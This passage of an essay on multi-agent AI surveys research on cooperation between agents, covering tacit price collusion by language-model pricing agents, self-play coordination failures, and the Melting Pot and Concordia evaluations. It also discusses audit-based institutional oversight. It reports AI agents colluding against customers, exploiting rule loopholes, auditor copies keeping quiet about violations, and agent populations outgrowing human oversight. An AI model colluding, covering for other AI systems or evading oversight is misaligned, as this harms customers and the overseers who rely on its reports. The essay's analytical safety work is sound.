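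The agents seem to have reasoned much like this. Fish and colleagues rewound some of the simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that worry about price wars was one cause of the high prices. The agents also tended to respond to a low price with several periods of low prices, as a firm does when it punishes a rival for undercutting.

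More capable models are unlikely to solve the problem. The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. They also mention a survey in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills were more likely to favour keeping prices high.

This is the strongest case here for a fault of the group, because each agent does what its owner asked and the harm falls on customers. Even instructions that pointed towards lower prices didn't restore competition, and firms would lose money by using them, so it would be hard to solve the problem by treating the worry about price wars as a weakness of individual agents. Regulators would probably do better to test pricing agents against one another and change the rules of the market. For example, Cartea and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that forcing sellers to choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct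 collusion.

Pricing programs have apparently raised profit margins outside the laboratory when competing sellers both used them. After German petrol stations began to adopt the programs widely in 2017, margins at adopting stations rose by 9% where they had competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted a program but did not rise if only one had, according to the economist Stephanie Assad and her colleagues. Testing one station's program against a competitor without one would therefore not have revealed the problem.

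Later work has found other ways that AI agents can limit competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, again without exchanging messages. It uses the same kind of market to study a group-level remedy, a public set of rules for all the firms' agents. It also cites work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A developer could help by removing those biases, even if the sellers' incentives stayed the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the firms use different language models.

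### What a test of one agent can miss

A tester can expose many individual weaknesses with one agent and some well-chosen messages, as Vaid did with the prepared files. This takes few resources and makes clear which agent needs retraining. But the tester has to know which messages to prepare, and a group may produce situations that nobody thought of.

Some dangers appear only in the combined behaviour of several agents. Hammond and colleagues describe how a person could carry out a cyberattack by splitting it into harmless-looking steps and giving them to different models. Each model might pass a safety test and be right to help with its step. Training the models to refuse such steps would also block much ordinary work, so it is better to look for suspicious combinations of requests, which may require companies to share information.

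Testing a group of identical agents is not enough either. The company Emergence AI built four simulated worlds, each with agents running on a different model, and a fifth that mixed agents running on all four models. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Claude agents stayed honest among themselves but behaved differently in the mixed world. Group size matters too, since it changed which convention agents settled on in experiments by Flint and colleagues.

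Nobody can test every combination of agents. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group may contain several copies of the same model, and each group could have different tasks, rules and connections. Anthropic has begun to study how agents interact, but says it is still very uncertain what these interactions will look like at scale. The most relevant tests can also be hard to arrange, because they may require competing developers to run their agents together without revealing commercial secrets to one another. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes.

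## What does the social view change about building cooperative AI?

Nobody can test an agent in every group it might join, so developers need agents that can cope with unfamiliar groups. The design claim is that AI research should train, test and govern populations as well as single agents. Under this claim, developers should train agents with varied partners, test them with strangers, and design the institutions that agents will work in as carefully as the agents themselves.

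### Practising with a copy of yourself

Imagine two robots that meet in a narrow hospital corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they get stuck. A robot that learns by meeting copies of itself soon settles on one side, and after that it never gets stuck in training. Which side it settles on is an accident. Suppose a fraction $p$ of training runs produce robots that always keep left, and the rest produce robots that always keep right. Two robots from separate runs then pass each other with probability

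$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

which is one half when $p=0.5$. Both robots have perfect training records, yet together they do no better than if each had tossed a coin. Most joint tasks involve several such choices. If partners must match on three of them, and each is equally likely to go either way, strangers succeed only one time in eight.

Self-play has produced superb Go players, but it produces poor partners for cooperative tasks. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best move and expects 3 points, so it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner's best move and expects 8 points, but gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

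Self-play also leads to less exploration when the players are on the same side. A rival keeps giving a learner reasons to change, but Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that two partners that have found one good way to work together have no reason to look for another. Partners whose interests fully coincide are therefore a poor source of the endless novelty described in the data claim.

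Carroll and colleagues tested AI agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, and both receive the same reward. Some agents had trained with copies of themselves, some in a small population of AI agents, and some with a model of a human cook. The researchers built this model by recording 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and training a network to imitate the players.

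Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In some cases, a person and one of these agents did better than two people together.

The self-play agents failed much as the robots in the corridor do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, each expected its partner to walk in a particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the other. The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. A team can therefore score well even when the agent leaves all the adapting to its partner.

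### Partners that never met

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start so that they could develop different habits. They kept three versions of each agent, which gave a pool of 96 partners: one untrained, one that earned about half its final reward, and one fully trained.

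In the second stage, they froze the pool and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from it at random. If $S(\pi,\rho)$ is the score that agent $\pi$ and partner $\rho$ earn together, self-play looks for a policy that makes $S(\pi,\pi)$ large. Fictitious Co-Play instead maximises the average over the pool $P$:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\rho\in P}S(\pi,\rho)$$

In the corridor, a robot that always keeps left has a perfect self-play score but passes only half of a pool that is evenly divided between left and right. A robot that watches which way its partner is heading and then does the same can pass all of them. Because the partners are frozen, they will never adapt to the new robot, so it has to adapt to them. (Two robots that both wait to follow might dither in front of each other, which this kind of training does nothing to prevent.)

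The beginners in the pool were essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained the new agent with the full pool and paired it with a model of a human player, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. Training with only the 32 experts reduced that to 4.7, and reduced deliveries with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0. The smaller pool does not explain the drop, because training with just 24 partners, made up of eight agents and their earlier versions, still gave 9.1. The corridor example is therefore incomplete, since a good partner has to cope with people who are slow or confused as well as people who have different habits.

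The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, ahead of teams whose agent had trained with a model of human play, and people also preferred it as a partner. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck until the participant moved.

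Strouse and colleagues also trained 32 agents that learned by playing with one another. These did worse, because agents that learn together come to play alike. This result is awkward for the social view, because the useful variety came from agents trained separately, much as groups of agents invented more in Little Alchemy when they shared less. A developer who follows the advice to "train populations" by putting many learners in one shared environment may end up with agents that all have the same habits.

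Another gap in the pool is that all its members want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups that were worth nothing. The paper proposes adding partners with unusual preferences to the pool. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will serve its partner's wishes, and that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

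Choosing the partners more carefully may help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested another way of training on varied conventions, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only its agent, of the four tested, scored significantly above the average for a team with an expert human, and the result was barely statistically significant.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

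Jha and colleagues ran an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested, which could undercut the case for varied partners. Carroll and colleagues wondered whether an agent that had to work in any kitchen, instead of just one, would need more general ways of coordinating, which might make self-play enough.

Jha and colleagues began with a game on a grid, in which two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, agents trained by self-play, meaning only with themselves, settle on an arbitrary rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down". This rule fails with a partner that learned the opposite. The researchers instead changed the squares and the starting positions in every game. An agent trained this way, also through self-play, scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen. An agent that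 always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

The same approach worked in Overcooked, where the researchers wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens. They trained each kind of agent for 3 billion steps, then tested it with new partners in 100 new kitchens. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero in all 100. They had apparently learned sequences of movements, such as walking to the third square from the left, rather than the general task of cooking onions and delivering soup.

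That comparison favours the new method, since only its agents had practised in more than one kitchen. A fairer test used two of the original kitchens and 80 people. The new agents had never seen these kitchens, but they scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in them. They scored lower than the best specialist, which was trained with E3T, a method that adds random actions to one partner during self-play and trains the agent to predict what others will do. But people rated the new agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the specialist, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suspect that adapting to people sometimes lowered the score, because the agents went along with poor plans.

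Changing the kitchen probably works because it removes arbitrary habits. "Red goes up" is useless when the squares may be anywhere, but "go to the square nearer to you" works almost everywhere, and a stranger may well discover it too. Keeping out of a partner's way is a similar rule. In the corridor, though, neither side is nearer or better, so varying the surroundings would not help the robots choose a side.

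Training needs variety, but not all of it has to come from other agents, which supports a weaker form of the proposal than the social view suggests. An agent learns what the job is by training in varied kitchens, and it learns from varied partners that people do the job differently and want different things. Jha and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of variety for later work.

### How Melting Pot keeps strangers in reserve

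Agents that look equally good in training can differ greatly when they meet someone new, so a developer also needs a test that includes strangers. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar companions, just as image-recognition researchers test a program on pictures it has not seen. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes each test as combining a "substrate", the physical world and its rules, with a "background population" of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test.

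Developers can make new tests with less work by training new companions for an existing world instead of designing a new world each time. Leibo and colleagues had earlier proposed that agents could generate training data by posing problems for one another, and here those problems also serve as tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second edition, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 tests.

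The tests vary how many strangers there are. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In "visitor" tests, the tested agents are outnumbered and usually have to fit in with local habits. In "resident" tests, they are the majority, and their way of cooperating has to keep working when a few newcomers join. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of a single agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

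One visitor test takes place in a field of 348 berry plants in three colours, where each colour ripens faster the more of it there is. A field of a single colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. Four visitors get twice as much reward from red berries as from any other colour, but the twelve locals all plant green, and the visitors have to go along with it.

Agapiou and colleagues used the tests to evaluate several standard reinforcement learning methods. In some groups of games, including a version of Overcooked, the trained agents playing with strangers did barely better than agents that moved at random. In one cooking test, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks, while the trained agents obstructed them.

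Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward did worse on average than selfish ones, partly because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. But in Clean Up, the game about clearing waste from the water supply, only the agents with a shared reward did significantly better than chance. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that a successful agent would need to balance its own interests and the group's differently in different situations.

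### What a high score can hide

Melting Pot converts each result $R$ to a scale that usually runs from the random agent's result to that of an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{exploiter}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

This can give bad agents high scores. Suppose random play loses 100 points, the exploiter gains 10, and the tested agents, which never cooperate, end up with 0. Their score is $100/110$, or about 0.91. Something like this happened in a game called Coins, where the trained agents appeared to do well although none had learned to cooperate.

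Another weakness showed up in a public contest, where the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 situations the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the results to estimate how good each entry was at particular kinds of cooperation. The top entries tended to do especially well in situations that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments, which was possible because the teams knew the environments in advance but not the other agents they would meet there.

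The main score also counts only the rewards of the tested agents, so an agent could score well by taking advantage of strangers. Leibo and colleagues recommend measuring how the background population fares when the new agents arrive, and whether any harm falls on a few of its members. A developer who plans to release agents among people should treat these measurements as essential, because the background population represents everyone who did not choose the agent.

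### Language models among strangers

The 2024 Concordia contest hid more from its entrants. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence so that an agent must achieve its goals with a wide range of companions as well as in a wide range of environments. It restricts the goals to those the agent can reach only by finding something that also benefits others.

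The contest took place in five text-based worlds, where a program called the game master described events and determined the result of each action.

| World | What the agents had to do |
|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, although each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Settle prices with other merchants over several rounds |
| Labour action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike |
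| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and keep their own villagers satisfied |
| Reality show | Talk to other contestants, then choose whether to cooperate with them in a series of games |

The teams could practise in some versions of these worlds, but the final test changed the time, the place, the number of players and the companions. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which could, for example, give the agent a memory or make it do calculations before it spoke.

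Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Their average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" the organisers used for comparison. Results varied widely, and in one situation the agents averaged almost 90% of the maximum.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each world with the abilities they thought it required. Agents' expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points with each of five labels: persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational agent in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents lost track of their goal or made selfish choices that did not match the strategy in their code.

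The contest is good evidence that clever surrounding code did not make Gemma 2 a reliable partner. It is weak evidence about the best models of 2026, since Gemma 2 was small even for 2024 and sometimes failed to produce a relevant reply. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice worlds, which suggests that they had fitted their code too closely to those worlds. A team with a far better model could still make that mistake.

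### From better partners to better rules

Hidden companions can reveal that an agent cooperates badly, but sometimes the solution lies outside the agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and colleagues, divides the subject into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose the two hospital robots belong to different companies and need the same lift. Understanding means working out what the other robot wants, believes and can do. One robot might work out, for example, that the other is trying to deliver urgent medicine. Communication lets the robots tell each other such things, which requires a shared language and some protection against lies. Commitment makes promises believable, so a robot that gives way now can count on getting its turn later. Institutions range from informal norms to legal systems, and here a hospital rule that medicine goes before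 laundry would be enough.

A good rule reduces the abilities the robots need. With the hospital's rule, they don't have to negotiate or keep track of favours, and a newcomer can use the lift on its first day. The rule can also settle which side of the corridor to use, which no amount of skill at cooking or bargaining could.

However, rules differ between places, and many are unwritten. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo and colleagues, is about how people know what to do in such cases. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a customer-service one. According to the theory, communities decide what is appropriate through conventions, approval and disapproval, and their standards change. People mostly follow these standards by recognising a kind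 of situation and doing what someone like them would do in it, rather than calculating which action would bring the most reward.

This describes well what the visitors in the berry field had to learn, and it gives developers a reason not to look for one list of good behaviour for every setting. It is weaker as a guide to how agents should behave, because a community can approve of the wrong things. The agents that copied an accepted cheat from their teammates were, in a sense, doing what seemed appropriate in their group. An agent needs to follow local customs about which side to walk on, but it also needs some standards that local approval cannot change.

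Evans and colleagues go further and propose "institutional alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A common method is to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. They point out that human societies do not rely on everyone being virtuous. A court, for example, gives the judge, attorneys and jury defined duties, and it can work whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles in AI systems, some filled by AI agents and others by people.

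They also want AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring program discriminates, and an AI working for the courts could examine risk assessments made by an AI in another branch of government. Otherwise, they argue, a financial regulator would have to send business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI trading systems. They make the proposal in a short essay and don't test it. But parts of it are plausible, because agents in earlier experiments learned to enforce rules when their designers gave them a reason to.

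### Can institutions hold agents that do not want to be held?

Courts work partly because most judges are honest most of the time. If the judge, the attorneys and the jury all wanted the same wrong verdict, their separate roles would not help. The danger is greater with AI because the same model may fill every role. Three auditors that each detect 70% of violations would together detect about 97% if their misses were independent, but only 70% if they were copies that missed the same ones. Copies may also share a motive to keep quiet about what they find. Checks and balances among AI systems therefore require systems that differ, ideally from different developers, and the number of auditors is a poor measure of safety.

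Agents may also get around the rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* describes a rule for taking turns that works well in a small group but fails in a large one, because agents learn to flood the channel before others can speak. Stricter rules can prevent this, but they also limit the independent action that made the agents useful. Human institutions can survive the same problem by changing their rules when people find loopholes, but AI agents may find loopholes much faster than a legislature can close them.

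A more serious worry is that agents could become far more capable than the people who oversee them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and they consider large groups of AI agents one possible route to it. They estimate that the computing power available for AI, counting gains from more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. Human judges could then examine only a tiny fraction of what agents did, and might not understand the cases they examined.

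Evans and colleagues would answer that AI auditors can keep up where people cannot. The auditors can handle the amount of work, but people then have to trust them. A better answer is that checking is sometimes much easier than doing. Lean could confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, even though it couldn't have produced it. A weaker overseer can hold a stronger agent to account wherever the agent can be required to produce something that a simple, well-understood program can check. But nobody has such a program for deciding whether a prison sentence was fair or a negotiation was honest, and Evans and colleagues most want institutions to protect decisions of this kind.

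### Skills that serve both sides

Making agents better at cooperation might be dangerous. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skill can help a group exclude outsiders, and that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. An agent that understands what others want can help or manipulate them. The ability to keep promises can help fishers share a lake or sellers collude to keep prices high. Persuasion, the skill that most distinguished the best Concordia agents from the simple baseline, can also be used to swindle people.

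Dafoe and colleagues recommend studying such harms as part of the field rather than stopping the research. Developers who want useful assistants will train them to negotiate and persuade, so these skills would be hard to avoid anyway. Tests can at least separate good uses from bad by measuring the effects on outsiders. Two agents can raise their joint reward by wasting less or by leaving a customer worse off, and a score that counts only the pair would be the same in both cases.

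The possible misuse of these skills strengthens the case for settling each model's values first. A model that will not deceive people is safer in any role, including ones nobody has designed yet, whereas a well-designed role protects people only while the agent stays in it. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. That is reasonable for a clerk whose work others check, but it is a poor basis for choosing auditors, because nobody checks the final auditor's work.

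Training each model well is not enough either. Pricing agents with better values would still not have known how to compete in a market that rewarded them for not competing, and the honest agents at Google DeepMind still needed someone to act on their reports. Developers can work on the models and the rules at the same time, but the agents need to be honest before a system is released. Developers can fix a bad rule later if the agents complain about it, and dishonest agents would have reason to leave it in place.
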